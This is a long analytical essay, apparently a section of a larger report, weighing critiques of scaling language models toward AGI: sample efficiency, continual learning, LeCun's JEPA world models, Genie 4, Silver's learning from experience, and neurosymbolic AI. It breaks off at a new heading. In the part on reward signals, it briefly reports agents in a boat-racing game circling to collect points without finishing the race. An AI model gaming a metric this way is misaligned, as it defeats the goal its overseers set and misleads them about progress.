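Fixing one of these faults need not fix the other. A model that updated its parameters every night would be learning continually, but if it needed ten thousand examples for each lesson, it would still be of little use as a new employee. A model could also generalize very well, understanding everything from one example, but forget it all overnight and need retraining every morning.

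### How large the gap is

People most often compare how efficiently children and language models learn by counting words. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, its open-weight model of 2024, on more than 15 trillion tokens, at least 150,000 times as many. But the child was learning one or two languages and some everyday facts, while Llama 3 was learning dozens of languages, law, medicine and programming. The child could also see and touch things, and had people to answer questions. The ratio is therefore a poor measure of how much more data a model would need to learn the same things as a child.

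Games give a cleaner comparison because the person and the machine learn the same task. According to rough figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, DeepMind's AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games of Go against itself. That is about 2,000 times as many as the roughly 50,000 games that Lee Sedol, the champion it beat, had played in his life.

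Some sceptics of near-term AGI claim that people learn the strategy game StarCraft II more than 2,500 times faster than DeepMind's AlphaStar. They credit AlphaStar with 60,000 years of play against itself and a professional player with 23 years of practice. They deliberately overestimate the player's practice by assuming sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35, but the 60,000 years also looks too high.

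*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, gives the rates needed to calculate how much experience its agents had. The team trained twelve agents for 44 days. The system for each agent processed about 50,000 steps a second and used every step twice, and a step covered 370 milliseconds of play on average. This comes to about 1,100 years of distinct experience for each agent and 13,000 for all twelve. Vinyals and Silver gave a lower number for an earlier version, saying on Reddit that the most any agent had played was 200 years, or about ten million games.

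| AlphaStar's experience | Compared with 23 years of practice | Compared with 2 years of practice |
|---|---|---|
| 1,100 years (one agent) | about 50 times | over 500 times |
| 13,000 years (all twelve) | about 570 times | over 6,000 times |

The two-year column is more realistic, because someone who practises ten hours a day for five years has played for about two years in total. Using a single agent is also fairer, because a professional's total doesn't include her opponents' practice. Together, these choices give a several-hundredfold gap. AlphaStar also began by imitating 971,000 human games, about eighteen years' worth, though professionals study other people's games too. The claim of 2,500 is therefore poorly supported, but the evidence still supports the conclusion that people learn this game far faster.

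A year later, a team at Tencent trained a system on much less play. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and trained for 57 days, which works out to about one fifty-sixth as much play as AlphaStar's twelve agents had together. It covered only one of the game's three races, so for that race the fraction was closer to one nineteenth. It beat two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1, although on a single map and in far fewer games than AlphaStar played.

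Han and colleagues, though, got some of this efficiency from what Chollet calls priors. They wrote rules that steered the system towards basic facts about the game, such as which building a player needs before producing a certain unit. They note that human players learn such facts by reading the instructions and trying them out in a few matches, whereas a game-playing agent must discover them through enormous amounts of play. Language models, unlike AlphaStar, can read the instructions, so the figures from games are good evidence about the game-playing systems of 2019 and 2020 but weaker evidence about the models that people now hope to scale into AGI.

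The gap seems still larger in driving, although Waymo's total mileage overstates how much experience its cars needed to learn. The Transformer article's writer needed 50 supervised hours to qualify for a licence in Florida. Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, but they kept accumulating miles after they could drive.

### Evolution as pretraining

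Before her first lesson, the learner driver had already spent sixteen years seeing, moving and predicting what other people would do, with a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Defenders of scaling say that pretraining is a model's counterpart to this preparation, and Karpathy has compared it to a crude version of evolution. On this view, one should start counting a model's experience after pretraining, when it is given a new task.

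Chollet thinks evolution can't have supplied much knowledge. Genes change slowly and can record only features of the world that affect survival and stay stable for very long periods. He suggests people are born with assumptions about objects, agents, small numbers and space, and share most of them with other primates. The small size of the human genome supports his view. Its roughly three billion base pairs would fit in 750 megabytes, and only some of them concern the brain. A frontier model's parameters take up hundreds of times as much space.

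But evolution could have produced a very good way of learning, which might take far fewer genes to specify than a library of facts. Chollet explicitly subtracts inherited knowledge of a task but not an inherited ability to learn, because he defines intelligence as that ability. So evolution may explain why people learn efficiently, but it is no reason to think they don't. By the same rule, if pretraining has made a language model better at learning new things, that improvement counts as intelligence, however many tokens it took.

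Sutskever answers that evolution plausibly prepared people for seeing and walking, but programming is too recent for that, and people still learn it with less practice and more reliably than models do. He takes this as a sign that the human brain has a better learning method. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, is less sure. He told Transformer that people may be better only at learning "the things that are relevant in the human world".

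An example of Chollet's supports Marblestone. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, a task that resembles navigation. When asked for the longest route instead, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. The problem has hardly changed, but their inherited sense of space no longer helps. Programming is also a less neutral test than it looks, because people designed programming languages to suit human minds. Still, Sutskever's argument requires only that people learn human work more efficiently than models do, and Marblestone's point doesn't undermine it if AGI means matching people at that work.

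### What a frozen model can still learn

In AlphaStar's trials, players on the game's public servers didn't know they were facing it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions didn't measure how well people could exploit the system by playing it repeatedly. A professional who lost to AlphaStar could study the match and return the next day with a new plan, while AlphaStar would play as before.

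Language models are in a better position, because they can learn in the following ways.

- **Weight updates.** Developers train the model further, which changes its parameters. The result lasts and can include skills that nobody could put into words, but it usually takes many examples. It can also damage what the model already knew, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.
- **In-context learning.** The model reads instructions or examples in its prompt and uses them straight away. A few can be enough, and the parameters stay the same, but whatever the model learned disappears with the conversation.
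- **Written notes.** Notes that the harness saves between sessions do last, but the model has to find the right one, and it learns from them only as well as it learns from any other text.

In-context learning is the best objection to the claim that models learn inefficiently. A model can correctly use a newly invented notation after seeing three examples, which is about as much explanation as a person would need. OpenAI found in 2020 that larger versions of GPT-3 gained more from such examples than smaller ones did. In Chollet's terms, a frozen network that does this looks more like a learner than a finished skill program.

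Patel accepts that in-context learning is real but doubts that notes can make it last. Patel imagines a saxophone teacher who sends each student away after one mistake and writes instructions for the next, who has never touched the instrument. No student would learn to play well, however good the instructions became. Like the medical programs of the 1970s, notes omit whatever the expert couldn't put into words. This matters less for an accountant, who can write down most of what she learned about a client, than for an editor, who might struggle to say why one cut works and another doesn't.

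In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz replies to Patel that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, the job is done. A company might spend weeks designing prompts and notes for a task, which is slower than training one employee, but it can then run the result as often as it likes. If it needs a thousand copies, this may still be cheaper than training a thousand people. This is a good reply if the task stays the same, but Patel claims that most jobs don't consist of such tasks.

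### Updating a model without damaging it

In 2025 several groups tried to make lasting updates less destructive. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a language model with a large bank of memory slots, only a few of which are active for any token. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts activated unusually often compared with ordinary pretraining text. The idea is that the model's other knowledge is mostly stored elsewhere and should survive.

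The researchers trained the model on facts from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, and then tested it on NaturalQuestions, a different set, to see how much it had forgotten. Ordinary training, which changes all the parameters, cut its NaturalQuestions score by 89%. A common method that trains only a small add-on to the network cut it by 71%. Updating only the selected memory slots cut it by 11%, and the model learned as much new material as with the other methods.

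This is a large improvement on the specific problem of forgetting. But the researchers taught the model facts, whereas an employee mostly learns skills and judgement. Also, if every further round of learning lowered the score by another 11%, the model would keep less than a third of its original score after ten rounds.

Patel predicted roughly this kind of progress in his December 2025 essay, published by the Dwarkesh Podcast. He wrote that within a year companies would probably release something they called continual learning, and that it would count as real progress. He compared this with in-context learning, which has improved gradually since GPT-3. He thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He expects AGI in the next decade or two, so he thinks the missing ability will delay AGI but not prevent it.

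### Whether scale repairs the inefficiency

Developers have become more efficient, but the best-known measurement is of computing power. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This doesn't show that models now learn from fewer examples, because a method can save compute by doing less arithmetic for each token while needing just as many tokens.

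Larger models need less data to reach a given loss, but the scaling law from the previous section limits the saving. Suppose both exponents are 0.3, and a model's size and its data contribute equally to the distance between its loss and the floor E. An infinitely large model would have no loss due to size, so its loss due to data could double without changing the total. Since 2^(1/0.3) is about 10, it would reach the same loss with about a tenth as much data. That saving is useful, but much smaller than a gap of several hundredfold, let alone 150,000-fold.

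Better training methods can also reduce the data a model needs. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how well a model could learn from a fixed 200 million tokens if compute were unlimited. They used larger models, kept them from memorising the text too closely and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimate that their best recipe could match a standard one while using about a fifth of the data. This progress took research as well as more compute.

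These results support the critics about pretraining, where more scale within one method saves only a limited amount of data. They don't measure how efficiently a finished model learns its next task. GPT-3's results suggest that scale helped with this, at least for what fits in a prompt. The critics would be right about learning after release only if larger models needed nearly as many examples of an unfamiliar task as smaller ones, or failed to keep what they learned. Researchers could test this by teaching models of several sizes the same new trade for a week, with the instructions and number of attempts a trainee would get, and checking a month later what each could still do.

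Even if every premise is right, the argument doesn't identify which other method would work. Chollet recommends systems that write programs and start with human-like assumptions about objects and space. Sutskever has declined to describe his approach in detail. Lin and colleagues kept a pretrained language model and changed how it stores new facts, which suggests that the other method could be an extra component in the models companies already scale.

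## The argument for world models and learning from experience

Yann LeCun and David Silver each propose an alternative to training on human text, and each has raised about a billion dollars to develop it. LeCun argues that a system can't plan without a model of what its actions will cause, and that a system doesn't learn such a model by predicting text. Silver argues that human data limit what a system can learn, so it should learn from the results of its own actions.

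Either of these claims could be right without the other, though people often treat them as one, and both men do want agents that have world models and keep learning. A system might learn how the world works from video without ever acting. AlphaZero, which Silver helped build, learned chess entirely from its own games but never had to learn a world model, because its programmers gave it the rules.

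The two men also disagree about which kind of learning a system should rely on most. In slides for a colloquium, LeCun (2022) compares self-supervised learning, in which a system predicts some parts of its data from others, to the sponge of a cake. He estimates that it provides millions of bits of information per sample when the data are video, compared with 10 to 10,000 bits when people supply the answers. In the best-known version of the cake comparison, reinforcement learning is only the cherry on top, because the system may receive just a single number as its reward after a long attempt.

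### LeCun's proposal

LeCun's case has roughly these premises:

1. To act well in unfamiliar situations, a system has to predict the consequences of the actions open to it.
2. A model that learns by predicting text can't do this well enough.
3. A model that predicts every visible detail wastes effort on things nobody could predict.
4. So AGI needs a world model that predicts abstract features of a situation.

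Someone can accept the first two premises and reject the third, as the developers of video-generating world models do.

In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) asked how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals. He proposed a system of six modules. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module computes a number that LeCun calls "discomfort", which the system tries to keep low. An actor looks for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. A short-term memory stores past states and their costs, and a configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand.

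The system can also skip planning and react directly to what it perceives, as an experienced driver brakes without thinking. LeCun (2023) compares reacting and planning to what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman calls System 1 (quick intuition) and System 2 (deliberate thought). According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, LeCun assumes that every module is differentiable. The system could then calculate how a small change to an action would change the predicted cost, and improve its plan without trying actions at random.

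The joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is his design for the world model. When people imagine a glass falling off a table, they expect it to break but don't predict where each splinter will land. A JEPA is meant to leave out such details too. One network, the encoder, turns an image or video into a list of numbers that describes it, and a second, the predictor, predicts the description of a missing or future part without having to reproduce its pixels.

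This creates a problem that a pixel predictor doesn't have. If the encoder gave every video the same description, the predictor would always be right and the system would have learned nothing. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) discourages this "collapse" by taking the correct answers from a second encoder, a slowly changing average of the first one's past versions. The training procedure can't adjust this second encoder directly to make the answers easier.

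### V-JEPA 2's robot experiment

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group built at Meta, is still the most complete public demonstration of the idea. The researchers first trained an encoder of about a billion parameters on more than a million hours of internet video by hiding parts of each clip and having the system predict descriptions of the hidden parts. Then they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor of 300 million parameters on under 62 hours of video of a robot arm. This predictor also received the arm's position and its next movement, so it could learn the effects of movements. It was not told the task, given a reward or told whether the attempt had worked.

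The robot then chose each movement as follows:

1. The encoder described the current camera image and a photograph of the goal.
2. For each of 800 candidate movements, the predictor produced the description it expected to follow.
3. A program scored each candidate by the distance between the predicted description and the goal's description.
4. The program kept the best candidates, drew new ones close to them, and repeated this ten times.
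5. The arm made the chosen movement, the camera took a new image, and the procedure started again.

In symbols, the planner looked for the action that minimised

cost(action) = | P(action, current state) − E(goal image) |

where E is the encoder and P the predictor. Assran and colleagues tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training videos. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. The success rates below are averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

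| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 with robot training |
|---|---|---|
| Move the arm to a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

Octo had learned from over a million recorded robot trajectories before the researchers trained it further on the same robot dataset. V-JEPA 2's predictor was trained on only 23,000. The comparison with Cosmos, a video-generating world model from NVIDIA, bears more directly on premise 3. In one of the laboratories, Cosmos never picked up and placed either object, whereas V-JEPA 2 succeeded with the cup in 80% of trials and with the box in 50%. Cosmos took four minutes to choose each movement, while V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds even though it considered ten times as many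 candidates.

This is good evidence that predicting abstract descriptions can reduce the computation needed for planning. It is weaker evidence about how well the system plans, because both systems in this comparison looked only one movement ahead. For the pick-and-place tasks, Assran and colleagues gave the system a photograph of the hand gripping the object and another of the object near its destination, and told it how long to pursue each. So people had already done much of what LeCun would want the planner to do. The researchers say the task would need longer-range planning without these photographs. They also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

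How efficiently V-JEPA 2 learned depends on whether one counts pretraining, as it does for language models. Its 62 hours of robot data is less time than many people spend learning to drive, but a person watching 16 hours a day would need about 170 years to watch its million hours of pretraining video. V-JEPA 2 also improved with more video, a larger encoder and longer training, so LeCun's approach still depends on scaling.

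V-JEPA 2 has the perception, world model and actor modules from LeCun's 2022 proposal, though its actor is simple and its cost module only measures the distance from a photograph of the goal. It has no configurator and can't break a goal into sub-goals. Randall Balestriero, a computer scientist who has worked with LeCun on JEPA models, says the biggest unknown is how to tell whether the abstract information they learn is useful for planning (蒋, 2026, *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*).

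### Errors that add up

LeCun has another argument against language models, which he made in several talks in 2023. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token has some chance of taking the answer somewhere wrong. If nothing brings it back, the chance that an answer of n steps is still right is

(1 − e)^n

where e is the chance of an error at each step. With an error rate of 0.1%, 1,000 steps all succeed about 37% of the time, and 5,000 steps less than 1% of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem couldn't be fixed without a major redesign.

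The arithmetic is correct, but the result changes if the system notices and repairs its errors. If it repairs nine errors in ten before they do any damage, only 0.01% of steps leave a lasting error.

| Share of errors repaired | All right after 1,000 steps | All right after 5,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| none | 37% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 61% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

Success still falls with length, but slowly enough to make much longer tasks practical. In other tasks, old errors stop mattering once the system is back on course, as when a driver drifts slightly in the lane and then corrects. Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 10% chance per step of getting back. It will be on course about 99% of the time, however long the task lasts.

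Today's models do both to some extent. A reasoning model often drops an approach that isn't working, and a coding agent can run its program and read the error message. If 0.1% of tokens contained a fatal error, models couldn't answer hard mathematical questions after many thousands of tokens, as they now do. LeCun's calculation raised a reasonable worry about the chatbots of 2023, which mostly replied without checking anything, but it doesn't show that writing one token at a time is a dead end.

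A system can't repair every mistake. It can't take back an email or restore a file that has no copy. It also tends to miss errors that come from a misunderstanding, because it checks its work with the same misunderstanding. These limits may partly explain why, as Transformer reports, frontier models are getting better at long, multi-step tasks but are often still unreliable at them.

World models have the same problem. Assran and colleagues acknowledge that V-JEPA 2's predictions become less accurate as they are fed back into the model, which is one reason it can't plan far ahead. It limits this error by making one movement and then taking a new observation. A coding agent that runs its tests after each change does much the same thing.

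### Whether models that predict tokens learn world models

LeCun's second premise would be false if models learned a good enough picture of the world by predicting text. The two best-known experiments on this are fairly old, and both used small models trained from scratch on one narrow kind of data.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on about 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs. The games consisted of random legal moves, and the model was given only lists of moves, never a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of about 0.01%. It hadn't just memorised games, because a version trained without any games that began with a certain move predicted legal moves in those games almost as well.

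The researchers then trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal activity, and these recovered the state of the board quite accurately. A probe alone can't show that the network uses this information, so they changed the activity to match a slightly different board. The model's predictions switched to moves that were legal on the new board. In 2023 Neel Nanda found that a simpler probe was enough if it classified discs by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, rather than by whether they were black or white.

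Keyon Vafa and colleagues got a less encouraging result in 2024. They trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York, and the models learned to produce valid routes almost every time. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' outputs, it contained streets that don't exist, some at impossible angles or passing over other streets. The models also performed badly when they had to take detours. With 1% of streets closed, one model's success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

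The kind of training data explains some of the difference between these results. Vafa and colleagues found that models trained on random routes through the city handled detours better than models trained on sensible ones. Random games also produced a more coherent world model in Othello than games between strong players did. Data from experts alone doesn't show what happens after a strange move. This is a problem for learning from text, which mostly records what people chose to do and write, but it doesn't show that predicting tokens is the wrong kind of training.

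In 2025, Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets, and it predicted their paths well. But when they trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its predictions did not follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formula that best described them changed from one set of solar systems to another. So a model can predict one kind of data well by using shortcuts that don't carry over to a related task.

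These experiments don't establish what a frontier model can do, since a large model is trained on street maps, physics textbooks and many other descriptions of the same world. Such a model can also build a world model while it works, without having one stored in its parameters, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote out symbolic models of unfamiliar games. LeCun's statement that language models "can't predict the consequences of their actions", which Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) quotes, is therefore hard to defend, since they clearly can in some settings. It is more plausible that they do it less reliably for physical and spatial situations. 蒋 quotes Melanie Mitchell making a similar point, that language models often make mistakes when a user uploads a map and asks questions about it.

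LeCun and Balestriero offered new evidence on 29 October 2026. According to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve*, their study found that a small model with good training data formed a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. If other researchers confirm this, it would be a strong argument that size is an inefficient way to get such a picture. It wouldn't yet show that the small model can use that picture to plan.

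### Generated worlds

Google DeepMind's Genie models generate every pixel, which is the approach that premise 3 rejects. Genie 4, which the company released to selected testers on 27 October 2026, turns a text prompt or an image into a photorealistic world with sound. Users can walk around in it and type to change the weather or add a person. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* reports that Google calls the ability to explore such worlds "a key stepping stone on the path to AGI" because agents could train in them before working in the physical world.

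Genie 4 keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model*. The improvement is hard to judge because Google had announced Genie 3 as "retaining consistency for a few minutes" (The Tech Portal, *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts*, 2025). TechRadar notes that details still drift and that objects can suddenly change or vanish.

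Vanishing objects are a nuisance in a game but a more serious problem when training an agent, because the agent may learn to rely on things that happen only in the simulation. For example, a robot might learn that it can clear a table by looking away until the plates disappear. World Labs, which Fei-Fei Li founded and AMD recently bought, has described a similar weakness in Genie 3 and one of its own models. In a passage that Transformer quotes, the company described their output as "what a viewer would see, not what is". Its newer model, described in World Labs' *Atlas* (2026), also produces explicit three-dimensional scenes, which should help objects stay in place. World Labs reports that Atlas improves with training compute and expects this to continue.

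Genie 4 is a simulator that an agent can use. It doesn't choose actions, so it also isn't a world model in LeCun's sense. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports an experiment in which the language model Gemini 4 Argon broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them. Language models also help Genie 4 keep its scenes coherent. If arrangements like this work well, it matters less that a language model has no world model inside it, because developers can connect it to one.

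DeepMind's Dreamer 4, from September 2025, puts the world model inside the agent. It learned to predict the video game Minecraft from recordings of people playing, then improved its behaviour by trial and error within its own predictions. It learned to mine diamonds, which takes thousands of actions, without practising in the real game. 蒋 writes that it did this without any demonstrations, but the recordings of human play were demonstrations of a sort.

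Danijar Hafner, who led the project, doubts that a world model should compress reality as heavily as LeCun proposes. Dreamer 4 learns to reproduce pixels but makes its predictions in an abstract space, so the choice between the two approaches is less strict than premise 3 suggests. People reason about causes, form hypotheses and model what other people are thinking, and the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum thinks it unlikely that developers could reproduce all this just by making either kind of world model larger.

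### The case against human data

In April 2025 Silver and Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", published "Welcome to the Era of Experience". According to The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence*, they predicted that agents would acquire superhuman abilities by learning mainly from experience, and that this experience would eventually far exceed the human data in today's systems. These agents would keep adapting for months or years, as people and animals do.

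The argument is that a system that learns by imitating people isn't trained to do anything better than they do, and that it also copies their mistakes. A language model trained on everything people believed 5,000 years ago would have given fluent explanations in terms of spirits. It could have found out that these were wrong only by testing them against the world.

One version of this claim is that a system trained only by imitation can't become better than those it imitates. This holds up well as a rough guide, but it isn't strictly true. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained a model on chess games between players with ratings of up to 1,000, and it played at a rating of about 1,500. Different weak players make different mistakes, and a model that picks the most common move avoids many of them. Still, nobody would expect it to reach world-champion level this way.

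Silver's company is acting on the much stronger claim that a system should use no human data. DeepMind's experience with Go supports it. AlphaGo first learned from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play and won all 100 games against the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, though it also had a better network design. StarCraft II counts against the claim, since AlphaStar began by imitating human players. A beginner who plays Go at random still finishes the game and learns who won, but random commands in StarCraft almost never add up to a working strategy, so there is little to learn from. Most real work is more like StarCraft, because random actions rarely produce a success that a system could learn from.

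### Where the rewards would come from

"Learning from experience" can describe quite different kinds of training.

| System | Starts from | Practises on | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | the rules and random play | games against itself | the rules of the game |
| A language model trained on checkable tasks | human data | problems that developers collect or generate | a program, such as a proof checker |
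| An agent that learns from open-ended experience | little or no human data, in Silver's plan | whatever situations it meets | real consequences, which somebody has to turn into a score |

AlphaZero had ideal conditions for learning from experience. The rules gave it a perfect simulator, every game had a definite result, and its opponent was always as good as it was. Language models have some of these advantages in mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers automatically, and this affects which abilities developers work on. But the models still learn very differently from animals. Transformer points out that people can handle open-ended situations where it is unclear which action deserves a reward, while models still struggle with them.

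Silver and Sutton suggest using measurable signals from the world as rewards, such as profit, exam results, energy use or a patient's heart rate. A user who wanted to get fitter might get an agent whose reward combined heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user could then say whether the results were satisfactory, and the system would adjust the combination. This has an advantage over asking people to rate untried plans, because raters mark down good ideas that they don't recognise as good.

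An agent can improve a metric without achieving what the metric was supposed to measure. OpenAI researchers trained agents to steer boats in a racing game, and the boats went round in circles collecting points without ever finishing the race. Adding more signals and letting users correct them makes this less likely, but users have to notice a problem before they can correct it. Adam Marblestone told Transformer that language models may be easier to make safe than agents that learn only from experience, because they inherit roughly normal human values from the text they are trained on.

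Real consequences also arrive slowly. AlphaZero played about 44 million games while learning chess. If each result took a month, as it might for a small business project, a million agents working in parallel would need 44 months to collect as many. An agent learning from open-ended experience therefore seems to need either to learn much more from each result than AlphaZero did or to practise in a simulation. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that world models are central to Silver and Sutton's vision. Although the two claims are separate, Silver's plan probably needs something like LeCun's world model to work outside games.

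### Whether practice adds abilities

Training on checkable tasks is the closest thing to learning from experience that companies use at scale. If it only brings out abilities that the model already learned from human text, it is poor evidence for Silver's claim.

In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after such training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem. But when each model had many attempts and needed only one success, the original models solved more problems. They concluded that training had made the models more likely to use solutions they could already produce, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

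For example, suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each problem in a set on any one attempt. Given 256 attempts at each problem, it will solve about 92% of them at least once. Training might raise its success rate to nearly 100% on half of the problems and lower it to zero on the rest. The trained model would be far more useful, but it would solve only half the problems, however many attempts it made.

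Mingjie Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA reached a different conclusion the same year in *ProRL*. They trained a small model for much longer on a wider variety of tasks, including logic puzzles. Afterwards it could solve some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt. The improvement was largest where the original model had been weakest. Lifan Yuan and colleagues taught a model invented operations on text and then rewarded it for applying two of them in a row. It got better at longer combinations it had never practised, while ordinary training on correct examples of the same problems didn't have this effect.

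These results don't necessarily conflict. Yue and colleagues studied shorter training in areas where the original model was already fairly good, so training had more existing ability to bring out. The meaning of "already had the ability" is also unclear. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the rate for each step to 90%, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. In practice, nobody could have obtained a solution from the model before training, though one could still say that training only brought out what was there. The same reasoning would imply that AlphaZero learned nothing new, since a network that plays random legal moves has a tiny chance of playing a perfect game.

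It therefore seems more useful to ask how much practice can improve a model beyond its initial abilities. OpenAI's recent answers to open mathematical questions suggest that the improvement can be considerable in areas with checkable answers, although much of it may come from a better pretrained model. There is hardly any evidence yet on how much models can improve through open-ended experience.

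### What AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence have shown

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it had no product and no research result of its own (LeMagIT, *Modèles monde*). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, said the project "starts with fundamental research" and that AMI isn't the kind of startup that can release a product in three months (Financial Express, *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*). In September, Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and now leads AMI's work on world models, described the company as still in a "research and building phase" (ClawBeat, *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets*, 2026).

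Most of the scientific evidence for AMI's approach comes from work its staff did before or alongside the company. Besides V-JEPA 2, that work includes VL-JEPA, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and video. LeCun and several engineers who later joined AMI published it in December 2025. LeMagIT reports that VL-JEPA roughly matched the best 2-billion-parameter models with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations, which is a useful gain in efficiency but not a new ability. Tech Times also covered two preprints from LeCun's circle in May 2026, one with a formal proof about what a JEPA learns and one with a benchmark on which current world models proved brittle.

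Ineffable Intelligence has shown less. Silver raised over $1 billion in April, and *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) reported in June that the company had chosen Google's cloud service to power the building of what it calls "superlearners". By September investors valued it at $5 billion, and it had hired six people whom it calls cofounders, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* (Kahn, 2026). These announcements concern money, computers and staff. The plan is credible because of AlphaZero and other systems built at DeepMind, and the famous ones all played games.

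Both companies are about a year old, so the lack of results is only weak evidence of whether they will succeed. AMI could make a much stronger case by having a robot pick up and place an object without being given photographs of the intermediate steps. For Ineffable, a comparable result would be a system that became good at some useful task outside games without any human data.

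## The argument for designed parts, and why half-built systems may fail every test

LeCun would have people design the modules of a system, but each module would still learn as neural networks do. Other critics of scaling want some parts to work differently. A neurosymbolic system joins neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. Gary Marcus, its best-known advocate, has made much the same case since 1998:

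1. A neural network generalizes well to cases that resemble its training examples, but not reliably beyond them.
2. General intelligence requires rules that hold for every case, however unfamiliar.
3. Programs with variables can express such rules and follow them exactly.
4. So AGI needs symbolic parts as well as neural ones.

Ben Goertzel, who helped make AGI a field of research, wants to combine many more parts. He has also argued that a system with most of its parts in place might do worse on any given test than a simple program built for that test. If so, researchers who rely on benchmarks could abandon a good approach shortly before it worked.

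### What variables add

In one of Marcus's early experiments, a small network learned to copy binary numbers, but saw only even ones, which all end in 0. A person who sees 0110 copied as 0110 and 1010 as 1010 will usually copy 1111 as 1111. The network tended to output 1110. Each output unit had learned its own connections, and the last unit had only ever had to produce 0. A programmer would write "output = x", where x stands for any input, so the rule works for numbers the programmer has never seen.

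Both answers fit the examples, so the network had not strictly made a mistake, but it had learned a rule that people find unnatural and that didn't generalize.

Today's language models partly escape this problem because a transformer uses the same parameters at every position in a text, so learning to copy one token helps it copy others. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic described "induction heads", parts of a language model that form during training without anyone designing them. They find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it, even in a random sequence, which is close to having a variable.

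In *Breaking news*, Marcus accepts that current models generalize to some degree, but says they have considerable trouble outside the space of their training examples. He blames this for their unreliable planning and need for enormous amounts of data. He also blamed it for driverless cars being "still just demos", which is no longer true of Waymo's cars.

His first premise is hard to test on a model that has read much of the internet. A critic can attribute its successes to similar examples in the training data and its failures to the lack of them. Puzzles that researchers can make larger without changing the rule avoid some of this difficulty.

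### A puzzle with more disks

The Tower of Hanoi is such a puzzle. It has three pegs, one of which holds a stack of disks, and the player has to move the stack to another peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. The same rule solves it for any number of disks, n:

1. Move the top n − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to its destination.
3. Move the other n − 1 disks on top of it.

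Solving the Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten. In 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on the puzzle for a paper called "The Illusion of Thinking". Marcus recounts in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* that the models could handle a few disks but failed completely with more. Putting the solution method in the prompt hardly helped, so the models apparently had trouble following the method as well as finding it.

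But the researchers had asked for a list of every move. As in LeCun's calculation of how errors add up, a model that had even a 0.1% chance of error per move and never corrected itself would fail the ten-disk puzzle nearly two times in three. With fifteen disks, the list of 32,767 moves was too long for the models to write out, though they began to fail well before that. Critics of the paper instead asked models for a short program that prints the moves, and the models wrote correct ones.

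People also make mistakes when they carry out a thousand steps in their heads, and nobody concludes that they can't understand a rule. So the experiment is better evidence that a network executes long procedures unreliably than that it can't represent them. This still supports a modest version of Marcus's case, since the remedy was a symbolic program.

### Hybrids that work

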